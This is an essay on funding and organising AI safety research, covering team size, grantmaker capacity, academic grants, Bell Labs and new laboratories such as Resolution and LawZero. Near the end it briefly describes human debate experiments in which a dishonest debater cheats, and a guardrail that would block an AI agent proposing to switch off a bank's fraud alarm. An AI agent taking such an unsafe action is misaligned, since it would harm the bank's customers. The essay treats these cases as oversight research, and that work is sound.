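Brooks accepted the case for small teams up to a point. More than 1,000 people worked on OS/360 at its peak, and the project took about 5,000 person-years. Brooks calculated that ten brilliant programmers, each 49 times as productive as the average, would still have needed ten years. As a compromise, he recommended Harlan Mills's "surgical team", in which one chief programmer designs and writes the system and nine others provide support, including a deputy, a tester and a toolmaker. A safety group built around one researcher with unusually good research taste could use ten people this way, but it would be a poor place to train new leads, because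 only the deputy gets much practice at making the main decisions.

### Do small teams produce more original work?

Some funders also favour small groups because they expect more original work from them. The best-known evidence is *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019), which analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014.

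They used the disruption index. For a given paper, let *a* be the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, *b* the number that cite both it and at least one of its references, and *c* the number that cite only its references. The index is (*a* − *b*)/(*a* + *b* + *c*). It approaches 1 when nearly all of these later papers cite the paper but none of its references, and −1 when nearly all cite it together with at least one of them.

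Disruption fell steadily as teams grew. In an earlier version of the study, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a highly cited paper, but 72% more likely to write a highly disruptive one. Nearly two thirds of the effect remained when the researchers compared the same people across teams of different sizes and controlled for topic. In UChicago News' *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech*, Evans advised funders to back many small, largely disconnected efforts and to expect most to fail.

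Two details in the earlier version weaken that advice for AI safety. The pattern did not hold consistently in engineering and computing, the fields to which most technical safety work belongs. Researchers in those fields publish mainly at conferences, and the database covered only journals. Small teams that acknowledged money from major government agencies were also no more disruptive than large ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that this may be because reviewers are cautious or because funded teams feel bound to their proposals. A funder who sets detailed milestones for small teams may therefore lose the benefit expected from them.

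Later critics have attacked the measure itself, because large teams tend to cite more references and a long reference list mechanically lowers the index. Suppose 30 later papers cite a paper alone, 10 cite it with one of its references and 60 cite only its references. Its score is (30 − 10)/100, or 0.2. If the paper had cited more background reading, 10 of the 30 might have counted as citing both, and the number citing only its references might have grown to 160. The score would then be zero, although the discovery is the same. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2024) analysed 7.8 million articles with this problem in mind and found that the effect of team size was tiny and turned positive at eight or more authors.

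Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, replied that the critics had counted only citations from the first five years. They argued that small teams' work often takes a decade to be noticed. They reproduced the positive result with a five-year window, but the result became negative again with windows of ten years or more.

Huang and Xie (2026) have since tested that defence in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*. They randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists were about as long as solo authors', then recalculated the index. Disruption now rose with team size at every window from two to thirty years. They also built a new index that compares a paper with one reference at a time and averages the results. It identified prize-winning and other celebrated papers much better than the old one, and its average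 rose from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more.

The reversal does not prove that adding people makes research more original, and Huang and Xie do not claim that it does. Larger teams may have more money or better topics. The new index also tends to rise with a paper's own citations, and larger teams' papers are cited more, so it may partly measure fame. But the defence based on longer windows no longer looks strong, and the 2019 result is now a weak reason for preferring small groups. All these studies also count a paper's authors, not an organisation's staff, and a laboratory of 80 people can publish most of its work in teams of four.

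### The funder's own capacity

A group may be ready to grow and still wait months for a funder to look at it. In May 2026 Luke Muehlhauser, who leads a grantmaking team at Coefficient Giving, argued that most of the philanthropic money meant for AI safety was waiting on a tiny number of advisers. He estimated that a new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Without that hire, the money would usually go unspent for another year.

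The estimate is consistent with the number of grantmakers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites a figure of 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers worldwide. Funders expect to give roughly $1.85 billion in 2026, which is an average of $31 million to $62 million per grantmaker. This average does not measure how much good one more grantmaker would do.

A commenter on Muehlhauser's post doubted that grantmakers were the bottleneck. The commenter said that Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell could each do some good with an extra $10 million, but offered the list as a proof of concept, without much thought about each name. The commenter also pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people, sometimes including the commenter, for a month or two to recommend grants worth millions. Either these quick judgements are good enough, in which case Coefficient Giving could make them too,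 or they aren't, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund may be doing harm.

Muehlhauser replied that a good organisation might still have a funding gap for any of four reasons:

- It might want to diversify its funders, and so be short of money from anyone other than Coefficient Giving.
- It might have good uses for more money, but none that met Coefficient Giving's standard for the return on a grant.
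- It might have become able to use more since its last grant, and staff could not recheck every grantee every few months.
- It might be waiting in the queue for a renewal or expansion.

Only the last two are shortages of staff time. The first is a shortage of other funders, which a larger team at Coefficient Giving would not fix. The second is harder to reconcile with having unspent money. A funder can reasonably hold money back if it expects to find better grants later. But Coefficient Giving itself argues for paying now, so its standard for topping up a good grantee should be fairly low, unless it expects to find much better grants next year.

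Muehlhauser's stronger point was that the staff time a grant needs depends on the kind of grant. Responding to applications is quick, and as far as Muehlhauser knew, nearly all of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants were made that way. Coefficient Giving increasingly looks for a gap in the field, sketches an organisation that could fill it and searches for a founder, which takes far more staff time per dollar. It had closed an open call for proposals to make room for this work. Both sides can be right, because five top-up grants need little investigation, while starting five new organisations could occupy several people for months.

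Funders also run short of supervisors. Muehlhauser said that new graduates had done well as grantmakers, but a team can hire only so many before it needs more experienced managers. Small teams can still grow quickly. The philanthropic adviser Longview went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and Coefficient Giving's technical safety team tripled in the same time.

The supervision model can also be used to estimate how much of the commenter's $10 million METR could spend on new staff. METR had about 31 technical staff in the 2025 count, so at 45% growth it would add 14 people in a year. If each cost $400,000 a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, the new staff would use $5.6 million. METR would have to put the other $4.4 million towards something else, such as higher salaries, reserves or computing. Computing could use a good share of that, since MATS (2026) budgets $8,000 a month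 for each fellow's computing, compared with a stipend of $5,000. A funder can ask an organisation for this breakdown before deciding whether the grant needs a full investigation.

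## Funding academic groups and individual researchers

University groups seldom receive grants as large as $10 million. USC Viterbi's *USC Engineers Offer Solutions to Stop Unsafe AI Behaviors* (2026) describes a more typical award, $400,000 from Coefficient Giving to three professors who want to build mathematical guardrails against misaligned behaviour. At a rough guess, a doctoral student costs about $100,000 a year including tuition and overheads, so the award would pay for about four student-years, or a little more than one per professor.

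### From grant to paper to the next grant

A professor applies for a grant to carry out a project. The grant pays a student or postdoc, who does most of the daily work and writes it up with the professor. The papers bring citations and a reputation, which help the professor win another grant and the student find a job. In *Towards Industrial Convergence*, Houssard (2025) takes this account of academic credibility from the sociologists Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar. Houssard adds that universities and grant agencies have tried to reward other kinds of output but still rely heavily on counting publications and citations.

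Professors funded this way have no product schedule, so they can follow an idea that most safety researchers find odd, as long as a few reviewers like it. Academic groups also train research leads. A doctoral student has to choose a question, discover that it was a poor one and choose again, and juniors in a large engineering team rarely get that practice. The technical organisations that John Teichman interviewed for MATS were short of people with that experience.

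The same arrangement discourages shared engineering, because fixing a paper's code after publication does little for anyone's career. Houssard cites research across several fields which found that most of the code academics share is poorly maintained and often does not run. Work that can't be published, such as a failed replication or a finding too useful to attackers, does little for a career either. A suite of dangerous-capability tests needs updating with every new model, and a student who spent three years doing that might not have a thesis.

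### What longer grants did for biologists

Some of these problems come from the terms of the grant, which a funder can change. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared two ways of funding academic life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) appointed people for five years, left them free to change direction and tolerated early failure. If it did not renew an appointment, it phased out the money over two years. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) mostly funded defined projects, reviewed them sooner and stopped paying when a renewal failed.

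HHMI picks outstanding scientists, who would probably have done well anyway. Azoulay and colleagues therefore compared 73 investigators HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes. They gave more weight to prizewinners whose earlier records resembled those of the HHMI group, and measured how each group's output changed after the appointments.

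The HHMI investigators published 39% more papers than the comparison group, and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also published 35% more flops, meaning papers cited less than their least-cited work from before their appointment. Azoulay and colleagues interpret the increase in both hits and flops as a sign that secure funding led people to take bigger risks. The flops are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because the investigators published more papers overall and the share that flopped hardly changed. The increase in hits is much harder to attribute to higher output, and the investigators also moved into new topics more than the comparison group did.

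It is uncertain how much of this would carry over to AI safety. HHMI provided money and prestige as well as patience, and the study cannot fully separate their effects. HHMI also chose among people with long records in a mature science, where a highly cited paper has usually been useful to somebody. In alignment theory, a highly cited paper may only be fashionable, and a tolerant funder could support a mistaken programme for years without discovering the mistake.

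Timing is also a problem, because Coefficient Giving is planning for the possibility that transformative AI arrives within the next few years, and a five-year appointment that starts in 2027 runs until 2032. Even so, many safety grants last only one or two years, which is shorter than the NIH terms that did worse in the comparison. For a theorist with a good record, a four-year grant without milestones seems a sensible risk. The case for such a grant is weaker for engineering-heavy work, where a funder can see early that a project is failing and has less reason to wait.

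### The Alignment Project

The main recent test of academic funding is the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched in July 2025 with just over £15 million. Companies, philanthropies and other governments joined, and by February 2026 the fund had more than £27 million. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that the first round funded 60 projects in eight countries. Awards ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*. The average works out at about £450,000.

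UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 teams and funded 60 projects, roughly one in 13 applications. The timetable in UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (2025) gave staff one week to sift the first applications, which is very little time to judge hundreds of outlines from fields as far apart as cognitive science and cryptography. Each shortlisted team then had four weeks to improve its proposal with a research sponsor. AISI planned to decide in November and announced the grants on 20 February, nearly seven months after the launch.

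Several of the winners were already eminent in other fields. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying mechanism design, the economics of rules and incentives, to the control of AI systems. As part of their project, they are studying what such a system should remember and what it should deliberately forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are working on optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model during training. With current optimisers, it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions training will reach. The solutions their optimiser reaches follow a known probability distribution, and they want to find out whether this lets developers steer training away from misaligned solutions. Some of the money went outside universities, including to LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded to build AI that is safe by design.

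People like these can already choose a direction and supervise others. In the supervision model, an organisation with ten research leads that grows by 45% a year needs almost five years to reach 60. AISI signed up about 60 teams, each presumably with at least one lead, in under seven months. Few professors will work on alignment full time, so these teams add less than 60 full-time leads would, but no single organisation could have hired that many leads so quickly.

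The government had said a second round would open in summer 2026, but AISI later closed applications and said it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". It gives no reason for the change, though it expects to offer other academic grants. An interruption like this does harm beyond the missing grants, because a professor deciding whether to train a student in alignment has to guess whether anyone will pay for the student's final years.

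The first grants were less than ten months old in early December 2026, so it was too early to judge the research by its citations.

### Why OpenAI paid for outside research

OpenAI contributed $7.5 million (£5.6 million), about a fifth of the fund and enough for a dozen average projects, but had no say in choosing the projects. It explains the grant partly as a division of labour. It considers frontier developers best placed to do research that needs the newest models and a great deal of computing, but sees no such advantage for them in many other kinds of inquiry. It also wants outside teams to try conceptual and theoretical ideas that fit no company's plans.

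OpenAI also treats outside research as insurance. Progress towards artificial general intelligence may depend on breakthroughs that change the alignment problem. Today's dominant methods might then stop working, and research that does not depend on them would become more valuable. For a funder this is the better argument, because it holds even if academics are no better than company researchers, as long as they make different mistakes.

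Academic groups may not differ enough from companies in what they study. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five AI companies and six American universities. Only 4% of the company papers and 6% of the university papers dealt with high-stakes matters in deployed systems, such as persuasion, misinformation or medical use. By the end of the period, however, only the academics were still studying ethics and bias. Strauss and colleagues used a language model to help classify the papers, mostly from titles and abstracts, so small differences in these percentages mean little.

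### Bringing mathematicians into the field

The Alignment Project supports researchers at their own institutions, while the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI) will bring them to the San Francisco Bay Area. Its scientific director, Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto, won the Fields Medal in July 2026 and immediately announced a move to OpenAI to work on safety. According to BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*, he thought the best place for that work was inside a machine learning lab. By September he had founded MAISI with Andrew Critch of the University of California, Berkeley. Jackson, in *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit*, writes that Tsimerman founded the institute instead of taking the OpenAI job, but Hemmadi (2026), in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*, writes that he took leave from Toronto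 to work at OpenAI.

Coefficient Giving took 12 days to approve the initial $10 million. AISI's open call took 17 times as long, but AISI had to rank hundreds of applicants, many of them new to the subject, whereas a funder can check a Fields Medallist's ability in an afternoon. Twelve days is a short time to assess whether such a person can also run a good safety institute.

MAISI plans to host up to 30 mathematics professors for a semester so they can learn from and work with people who build frontier models. Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* reports that the first full semester starts in January 2027. The institute will run seminars and working groups much as a mathematics department does, but it will skip peer review and publish lecture notes or blog posts when speed matters. Tsimerman says that he and his colleagues do not want credit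 and would be "thrilled to be scooped". The institute is also hiring theorists from computer science and physics and looking for more donors.

Some mathematicians were interested in AI safety before MAISI existed. The Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Mathematical Science of AI Safety*, a six-week programme in late 2025, was for people who wanted to contribute but did not know where to start. Tsimerman's case for recruiting mathematicians is that nobody yet has the right ideas for a safe superintelligence, and that mathematicians are used to working without knowing the answer.

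Mathematicians usually know exactly what the question is, but in alignment much of the difficulty lies in stating it, and a visitor with one semester may spend half of it learning why earlier attempts to state the question failed. Tsimerman himself gives another reason for doubt. In Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, he expects AI to become "robustly superhuman" very shortly at what professional mathematicians now do. If he is right, AI will soon supply the proofs, and the visitors will matter mainly for choosing definitions and deciding which theorems would make anyone safer. A good early test of MAISI would be how many of the 30 visitors are still working on safety a year after they go home, and whether other safety researchers use anything they produced.

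### What academics lack

Computing is the easiest shortage for a funder to fix. The Alignment Project included up to £5 million in cloud credits from Amazon Web Services, according to CIFAR (2025), a Canadian research organisation that helped fund the project. Spread evenly over 60 projects, that is about £83,000 each, which is enough for substantial work with small models but far too little to train anything close to a frontier model.

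Access to models is harder to buy. OpenAI offers free use of ChatGPT to 100,000 academics, which R&D World's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* describes as part of a $250 million programme for outside science through 2027. The company also runs a safety fellowship for individuals from September 2026 to February 2027. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026) lists a stipend, computing support, credits for OpenAI's models and mentoring by its staff, but no access to its internal systems. These offers give outsiders more use of finished products, but they do not help a professor who needs to see how a model changes during training or what it does for millions of users.

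Strauss and colleagues list material that only companies hold, including user logs, reports of safety failures and the data used to shape a model's behaviour. They add that companies usually have to approve what their academic collaborators publish. The universities in their sample wrote 795 safety papers and the companies wrote 383, yet Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for safety work than any of the universities. Unequal access may help explain this difference. Fame must also account for some of it, since people cite the companies whose models they use.

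Academic groups also lose people. Houssard repeats an older estimate that about 70% of new AI doctorates go straight into industry, and Tsimerman's announcement shows that senior academics can leave just as suddenly. Where they go matters more to a safety funder than the fact that they leave. The field gains when a graduate joins METR or an in-house safety team, even though the university loses them, but both lose a graduate who goes to work on advertising. A professor's departure does more damage, because the students lose their supervisor. MAISI's semester may reduce the temptation to leave by letting professors work alongside company researchers without giving up their posts.

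Funders have made less progress in reducing the pressure to publish. OpenAI's fellows must each produce a substantial output, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset, in under five months, which favours topics likely to yield results even more than a normal grant does. MAISI's visitors can skip peer review during their stay, but they will return to departments that judge them by how many papers they publish.

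Working with industry might help with neglected software. Houssard studied about 9,250 AI papers with linked code and found that both the papers and the code were more successful when academics and company researchers worked together. This may only be because stronger researchers are more likely to join such teams. The mixed teams also chose questions closer to the ones industry favours, so a funder who pays for collaboration to get better engineering may lose some of the independence that was the reason for funding a university.

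The same pressures discourage studies of how AI affects people, even though universities have psychologists on site. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, 71% of them academics, and interviewed 17. Researchers from every discipline wanted more evidence about these effects. The main obstacles were time, money and finding participants, and many also reported friction with mentors or institutions. Having a language model play the user is quicker and cheaper. The interviewees had volunteered and were probably keener on research with human participants than most of their colleagues, but a grant could remove the practical obstacles they describe.

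Newcomers also know little about safety, and AISI sought people who might never have considered alignment before. It addressed this with the research sponsor, followed by continuing advice from its alignment team, some of whose researchers have since moved to Resolution. Without such advice, economists and physicists will tend to find problems that belong to their own fields, much as Wentworth's drunk searches under the streetlight.

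A small grant can also keep someone working on a hard problem. ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists 15 awards of up to £500,000. One supports Francis Rhys Ward's group in formalising the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, the same problem Alice abandoned in Wentworth's example.

### Suitable problems and the speed of growth

Academic groups suit problems that still lack an agreed framework and that a few people can work on with pen and paper or small models. Examples include a theory of how trained models generalise and much of the mathematics behind debate. Academic groups also suit basic interpretability research on open-weight models, human studies, and independent checks of methods that companies have published. Universities are poorly suited to testing unreleased models or maintaining tools that other people will rely on for years. A professor can still build the first version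 of a tool if another organisation has agreed to maintain it.

This form grows by adding groups, since a professor with four students cannot supervise 40. A funder can add groups within months, but the groups do not use much money. If AISI had funded all 101 shortlisted teams at the average award, it would have spent about £45 million ($61 million), or around 3% of what AI safety funders expect to give in 2026. A funder would have to make more than 800 awards of that size to spend $500 million, and AISI received only about that many applications in total.

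Training new research leads takes longer. A doctoral student who starts in 2027 will probably finish between 2030 and 2033. Fellowships for individuals are quicker and cheaper. At the rates MATS pays, ten weeks of stipend and computing cost about $30,000, so one average Alignment Project award would cover 20 fellows, excluding housing and staff costs. But each fellow needs one of the field's scarce research leads as a mentor, whereas professors supervise their own students.

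A funder who wants to expand academic work quickly could start with the 41 teams that AISI shortlisted and turned down. These teams have already spent four weeks improving their proposals with a sponsor, and expert reviewers have assessed the proposals. OpenAI described its contribution as a way to pay for more projects that had passed review, which suggests that limited money was part of the reason more projects were not funded. Funding all 41 at the average award would cost about £18 million.

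## Building a large, long-lived laboratory on the Bell Labs model

Academic grants produce separate results, and no professor has the job of combining them into something an AI developer can use. Bell Labs combined research results into technology for the telephone system. A safety funder who wants to copy Bell Labs has to work out how much of its success came from the way it organised research and how much from AT&T's monopoly.

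### How Bell Labs worked

Telephone customers paid for Bell Labs. AT&T ran most of the American network as a regulated monopoly. Its local telephone companies passed it a share of their revenue, which paid for research, and Western Electric paid to develop the equipment it would make. Regulators let the companies include these costs in telephone charges.

This income was much steadier than a manufacturer's sales. Pierce (1975), in *Mervin Joe Kelly*, considers it far more favourable to research. Even Kelly, who became Bell Labs' director of research in 1936 and its president in 1951, had to fight for money. He twice offered his resignation to AT&T's president because he thought important work was underfunded, and he got the funds both times.

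By the early 1980s Bell Labs had about 25,000 staff and a budget of roughly $2 billion a year. Even without adjusting for inflation, that is more than all AI safety funders together expect to give in 2026. By the usual estimate, only about a tenth of the effort went into basic research. A tenth of the budget, about $200 million, is closer to what a single safety organisation can now raise.

Kelly divided the technical work into three areas. The first, research and "fundamental development", had no schedule. Fundamental development meant learning how to build a new kind of device before anyone designed a product around it. In the second area, systems engineers, who made up about 10% of the scientific and technical staff, decided which new telephone systems were worth developing and what each should do and cost, and set the broad technical plan. The third, specific development, followed that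 plan on a tight schedule, from a laboratory model to a field trial to a design that Western Electric could manufacture.

The systems engineers linked the telephone network to the researchers. Kelly recruited them from research, development and network operations, choosing people with a talent for objective analysis. In their study for the Nike anti-aircraft missile, they found that the necessary knowledge already existed, except in one area of radar. Researchers filled that gap before full development began. Kelly had seen other military projects run research and development in parallel to save time, and he thought this had slowed them down.

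Kelly also believed that industrial researchers needed the same freedom as university scientists. He put a separate professional staff in charge of budgets, workshops and typists so that research managers could spend their time on research.

Pierce, who worked at Bell Labs under Kelly and admired him, doubted that the design would work without a leader like Kelly. Even if a funder copied the organisation chart exactly, research under weak leadership could drift away from the organisation's purpose, and everyone else could ignore it. Systems engineers could lose touch with both the science and the network, and support staff could come to care more about tidy budgets than about what scientists need.

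### From telephone problem to transistor

Long-distance calls needed amplifiers, and for decades these were vacuum tubes, which used a lot of power and eventually burned out. Kelly knew these limits well because he had earlier led the group that raised the life of a telephone tube from 1,000 hours to 80,000. As director of research, he wanted to replace the tubes with something better.

William Shockley, a physicist, joined in 1936. He later attributed an early design, which he believed would have worked, to Kelly's push for new devices that the telephone business could use and to new theories about why copper oxide conducts current in only one direction.

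After the war Kelly set up a solid-state physics group that mixed theorists with experimenters. Shockley designed an amplifier in which an electric field would control the current through a piece of semiconductor. It should have worked in theory, but it barely responded when tested. John Bardeen, a theorist, suggested that electrons trapped at the surface were shielding the interior from the field. Bardeen and Walter Brattain, an experimenter, investigated these surface effects together, and in December 1947 they built a device that amplified a signal.

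The physicists who developed the transistor also depended on colleagues in other fields. *The Changing Structure of American Innovation* (Arora and Belenzon, 2023) notes that Bell's metallurgists had learned to purify semiconductors, and to add useful impurities, while making radar parts during the war. They later purified germanium until impurities made up as little as one part in ten billion. Colleagues found a way to grow crystals with the necessary junctions already inside them. Arora and Belenzon argue that Shockley's later version of the transistor would have failed commercially without such advances.

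Kelly immediately formed a fundamental development group, close to the researchers, to learn what engineers would need to know to design transistors for many uses. He did not ask the physicists to turn their discovery into a product. The Bell System began using transistors in its network in 1952, five years after the first device and 16 years after Shockley arrived.

### Why corporate laboratories declined

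The US government sued AT&T in 1949 for monopolising telephone equipment. Under the 1956 consent decree that settled the case, AT&T kept Western Electric but had to license its existing patents, mostly free of charge, and stay out of most businesses other than regulated communications. Other companies could now build on Bell's inventions, often in markets that AT&T could not enter. Bell Labs survived because telephone revenue still paid for it, and its later work included the Unix operating system.

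The break-up of 1984 did more damage, because AT&T gave up its local telephone companies and with them the revenue that had paid for research. It kept most of the laboratory but now had to compete for long-distance customers. In 1996 it put most of Bell Labs into a new equipment company, Lucent, which later merged with Alcatel and now belongs to Nokia. Noll (2015), in *Memories, A Personal History of Bell Telephone Laboratories*, reports that some people think Bell Labs no longer exists, although a research unit of that name was still working at its old Murray Hill site.

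Antitrust law can't be the whole explanation, because companies that nobody broke up also withdrew from science. In the 1960s DuPont published more articles in the leading American chemistry journal than MIT and Caltech combined. Between 1994 and 2015 the company's scientific articles fell from 749 a year to 245, while its patents roughly doubled. Across American business, research fell from about 30% of research and development spending in 1985 to less than 20% in 2015.

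Arora and Belenzon think one reason was that rivals gained too much. A company that publishes research helps its competitors as well as itself, so the work pays only if the company's own gains are large enough. They measured both effects by counting how often patents cited corporate science. Citations from rivals' patents grew faster than those from the company's own, and by 2015 were about twice as common. Later-stage government purchases made without competition, which could reward a company for earlier research, also fell from nearly 60% of federal contracts in 1980 to about 30% by the mid-1990s.

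The effect on the wider economy is less certain. People often blame the loss of corporate laboratories for slower productivity growth, as Knott and Vinokurova note in *The Impact of Corporate Research Labs on Firms’ R&D Productivity* (2021). Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2025) offer some support for this view in *The reorganization of the American innovation ecosystem*, finding that patents now make less use of novel science than they did and that this decline is correlated with large companies' withdrawal from research. However, both trends could have a common cause.

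The spillovers that discouraged companies are the purpose of a charity's AI safety work, because the charity wants every developer to use its results. However, it has no customers who automatically pay for the research, as telephone subscribers did for Bell Labs.

### What a safety laboratory can copy

| Feature of Bell Labs | Can an independent safety laboratory copy it? |
|---|---|
| Theorists, experimenters and engineers in one place | Yes, if it can hire them |
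| Separate staff for budgets, buildings and services | Yes |
| Systems engineers who turn users' needs into research questions | Partly: they would need to see how developers train and deploy models |
| Results given away freely | Yes, except results that could help an attacker or speed up dangerous AI |
| Decades of steady income | Only with an endowment or an unusually patient funder |
| A network that supplied problems and used the answers | No: developers own the models and decide what to adopt |

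In *Rebuild Corporate Research for a Stronger American Future*, Tsao (2025) proposes a way to fund such laboratories without a monopoly. About ten companies would each host a laboratory with a budget of $120 million a year. The host would pay about $20 million of that, and government or philanthropists would pay the rest. Each laboratory's leaders could run it as they liked for ten years. The funders would then judge the laboratories only on their contributions to public science and renew the best seven or eight.

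One such laboratory would need $100 million a year from outside funders, a little over 5% of what AI safety funders expect to give in 2026, so they could afford one or two. An endowment that spends 5% of its value each year would need to hold $2.4 billion to pay the full $120 million a year indefinitely.

Finding a suitable host company is the harder part. Frontier AI developers have the richest supply of safety problems, and Arora and Belenzon name AI as a field where corporate research still flourishes. A developer that hosted a safety laboratory could supply models, data and real failures, but it might also prefer to keep some findings private. An independent laboratory avoids that conflict but has to negotiate for access.

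### Resolution's case for a large organisation

Resolution, which launched as Sequent, wants people to have good reasons, before anyone trains a superintelligent system, to expect it to behave well. It calls most developers' methods reactive. These methods may work, but they give little insight into when they will fail. Resolution planned to grow to the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, with its main office in Berkeley and other researchers in London, Melbourne and elsewhere.

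Resolution's $160 million from Coefficient Giving consists of a base grant of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on how well it hires and how much computing it needs. Confirmation came six weeks after the first conversation. If each employee costs $400,000 a year, the same illustrative figure as before, the base grant would pay for 60 people for four and a half years. Resolution also plans to spend heavily on computing, so the money will probably run out sooner.

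The founders argue mainly that several theoretical directions will progress faster together. Developers may be able to use singular learning theory to find when in training a model's behaviour is easiest to change, but they also need a signal for what the behaviour should be. Scalable oversight, which uses AI systems to help supervise other AI systems, may supply it. Scalable oversight in turn needs learning theory, because a debate between two models could have an honest equilibrium, meaning that neither could do better by lying, and still be useless if ordinary training never reaches it. If groups in separate organisations exchange ideas only every six months, and superintelligence is a few years away, they will have time for only a few exchanges.

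Geoffrey Irving told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours about experiments that Beth Barnes ran with human debaters while he was at OpenAI. Two people argued over the answer to a physics problem in front of a judge who had not seen it. Barnes found several ways to cheat and fixed all but one. The dishonest debater could give a long argument with a flaw that neither side could locate, then point out that an honest opponent should be able to find it. Theorists can easily describe this in a mathematical model, but Irving says that nobody has a good solution. Like Shockley's failed amplifier, this experimental result gave theorists a precise problem. OpenAI was a much smaller organisation then, so the episode supports putting theorists and experimenters together more than it supports having 80 of them.

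Size also has more practical advantages. Developers may refuse to share their newest models with an organisation that lacks strong security, and one security team can protect several research programmes. The programmes can also share software for running AI agents, which much of Resolution's plan depends on. Donors can give large sums more easily to a single large organisation. At launch, Resolution's founders hoped to raise $100–150 million, and at least ten times more if they could show that the approach worked.

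Resolution has a federated structure to preserve the strengths of small teams. A few research directors each run a division, with substantial control over its direction, culture and hiring, and all report to Irving. This is more like a group of small laboratories than Kelly's Bell Labs, where one powerful manager judged programmes personally and systems engineers set the plan for development. The structure should limit the effort spent on coordination, but it also lets a division ignore the others.

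The founders would have had better access to models at a developer, but they gave two reasons for staying independent. If they find only obstacles to alignment, they want to be free to say so loudly. They also think that safety research inside developers has narrowed to a few mostly empirical approaches, and that newcomers get pulled into urgent work on current models. Resolution admits that it could get pulled into such work too.

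### Hiring and progress so far

Resolution also admits that it may worsen the shortage of research leads, because it is trying to hire some of the people other new organisations need. At launch it had no plans to take on beginners who need a lot of mentoring, and it accepted that this might reduce their opportunities. It hopes to partly offset these effects by publishing openly, sharing software and urging funders to support smaller groups. The base grant also includes a small budget for grants to others.

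Resolution has grown quickly so far. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* reports that within a couple of months it had merged with Timaeus, found an office and was approaching 30 staff. Some of them came with Timaeus, so the field gained fewer people than Resolution did. Resolution was also looking for a chief operating officer to work alongside Irving and help divide money between research programmes, build partnerships with developers and raise the next, much larger round of funding.

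A listing on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* describes an organisation "scaling to 60+ staff in six months". In the supervision model, a group of 30 that grows by 45% a year reaches about 63 after two years, so the original target of 40 to 80 was realistic even without hiring many leads from outside. Doubling in six months would require recruiting experienced people from elsewhere. The conditional $52 million may add to the pressure to hire quickly, because it depends partly on hiring success. A funder could reduce that pressure by releasing the money when the existing divisions have work for more people.

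Several of the recruits are themselves leads. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen announces that he is joining Resolution with Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni. They will continue the tradition of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early alignment organisation that tried to build a new theory of minds and agents. Their current projects include studying the nature of concepts and developing better foundations for game theory. Unlike Resolution at its launch, the team plans to hire interns and junior researchers eventually.

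Gillen's announcement is also good evidence about how the federation works. The team hopes AI will speed up its research, but Gillen isn't sure by how much. He worried that the organisation's automation work might make AI more capable in general, though his best guess is that it will avoid this. He writes that joining is not a moral or technical endorsement of everything else Resolution does, and he thinks delaying superintelligence generally matters more than technical safety research. A director who can say this in public has real independence, which also means that two divisions may disagree about what the organisation is for.

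Resolution is also adding other subjects, including philosophy, for which it has advertised a job (*Research Scientist, Philosophy Program*). These are signs of successful recruitment, but it is too early to expect the results that would justify the structure, such as a learning theorist's discovery that changes how the oversight researchers train their models.

### LawZero and its single programme

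Yoshua Bengio's LawZero is also becoming a large laboratory, but it is organised around one idea. Bengio, a Turing Award winner, launched it in June 2025 out of Mila, the Quebec AI institute he also founded. In September 2026 it secured C$300 million from the Canadian and German governments, which is more than Resolution's grant even when converted to US dollars. BetaKit reports that the money will pay for a larger research team, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing in Canada.

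In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio describes the Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. It would treat a person's statement as evidence that the person said it, not necessarily that it is true, and look for the explanations that best fit all such evidence. It would answer a question with the probability that a claim is true.

Bengio first wants to use the Scientist AI as a guardrail. If a bank's AI agent proposed switching off a fraud alarm, for example, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that this would cause harm, and the guardrail would block the action if the probability was too high. Later, he hopes to use the Scientist AI to suggest scientific hypotheses and perhaps to design inherently safe agents.

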